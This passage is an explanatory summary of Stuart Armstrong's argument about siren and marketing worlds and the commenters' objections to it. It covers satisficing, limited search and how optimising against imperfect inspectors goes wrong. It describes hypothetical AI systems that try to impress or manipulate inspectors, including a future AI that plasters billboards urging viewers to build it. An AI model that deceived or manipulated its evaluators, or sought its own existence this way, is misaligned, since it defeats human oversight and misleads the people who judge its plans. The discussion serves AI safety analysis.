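Armstrong's remedies all involve searching or selecting less aggressively. One, called satisficing, is to choose at random among the worlds that seem good enough instead of taking the best-looking one. Another is to search only a limited random sample. If one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world, a search of 10¹⁰² worlds should find about a hundred acceptable ones, with only a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of finding a dangerous one. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody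 knows the real proportions. A commenter suggested taking the first acceptable world found, which Armstrong thought was an improvement.

The most practical proposal is to consider only the worlds that could follow from a few real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to 2²⁵ worlds, or about 33.6 million, which is small by the standards of this argument. These worlds are more likely than random ones to include something good, because people chose the decisions for their importance. Crucially, Armstrong adds that none of the decisions may involve switching on an AI system that tries to impress the inspectors.

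Several commenters doubted that the best-looking world would be bad. One argued that it is probably not the best world, but isn't necessarily worse than one picked at random from the acceptable worlds, and that an honest estimate of value should still be the best guide available. Armstrong answered that resources used to make a world seem good can't also be used to make it good, just as a world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

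Each side is right about some cases. Suppose that true values and the inspectors' errors are independent, average zero, and follow normal distributions with the same spread. A plan that scores 6 is then worth 3 on average, and one that scores 8 is worth 4. The winning plan is worth less than its score on average, but a higher score still predicts a better plan. This changes if a few plans can produce enormous errors, because those plans then get the top scores. A town that compares ten designs by ordinary engineers is probably in the first situation. A system that can search billions of plans, including ones that influence the inspectors, could easily be in the second.

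Another commenter argued that good things tend to come together. A car designed for speed and efficiency will also be aerodynamic, and a society with few abortions would probably also have less poverty and fewer unwanted pregnancies. Armstrong replied that the world with the fewest abortions might have no conceptions, or no people. The commenter's argument has some force for plans that resemble ones people have already tried, because the usual connections hold there, but nothing makes an unrestricted search preserve those connections.

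Satisficing can fail when many bad worlds look good. One commenter pointed out that AI systems with almost the right goals might be much more common than systems with exactly the right ones, and could produce many such worlds. If the million plans included a thousand marketing plans instead of one, a random choice among the plans that passed would select a marketing plan nearly three-quarters of the time. Armstrong conceded that satisficing also fails if a malicious designer supplies the list of worlds, since every world on it may be a siren, in which case choosing at random gives no protection.

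Inspecting a possible future can also be dangerous. A commenter imagined a future containing an AI system that wants to exist and knows that people are looking at predicted images of its world. It covers the Earth with billboards that carry persuasive arguments and instructions for building it. The inspectors read them and comply, even if they were only making a trivial decision, such as which shoelace to tie first. Standards for accuracy, completeness and balance would not rule out these images, because they show the billboards accurately. A certifier would have to keep the future's own messages from the evaluator, and perhaps describe them in neutral words instead.

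Paul Christiano, whose proposal had partly prompted the post, questioned why anyone would make the search more powerful than the evaluation. His proposal had used exhaustive search only to find formal descriptions of physics and of human brains, not to look for good worlds. Armstrong replied that a powerful search needs only a powerful AI system, while an excellent evaluation requires nearly solving the problem of specifying human values. If Armstrong is right, the search will tend to become more powerful than the evaluation unless people deliberately limit it.

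The bluntest criticism in the comments is that these remedies do the wrong thing less effectively. A later commenter asked whether the examples were a reason to model uncertainty about human values carefully and optimise with that in mind, rather than a reason not to optimise. Armstrong largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful.
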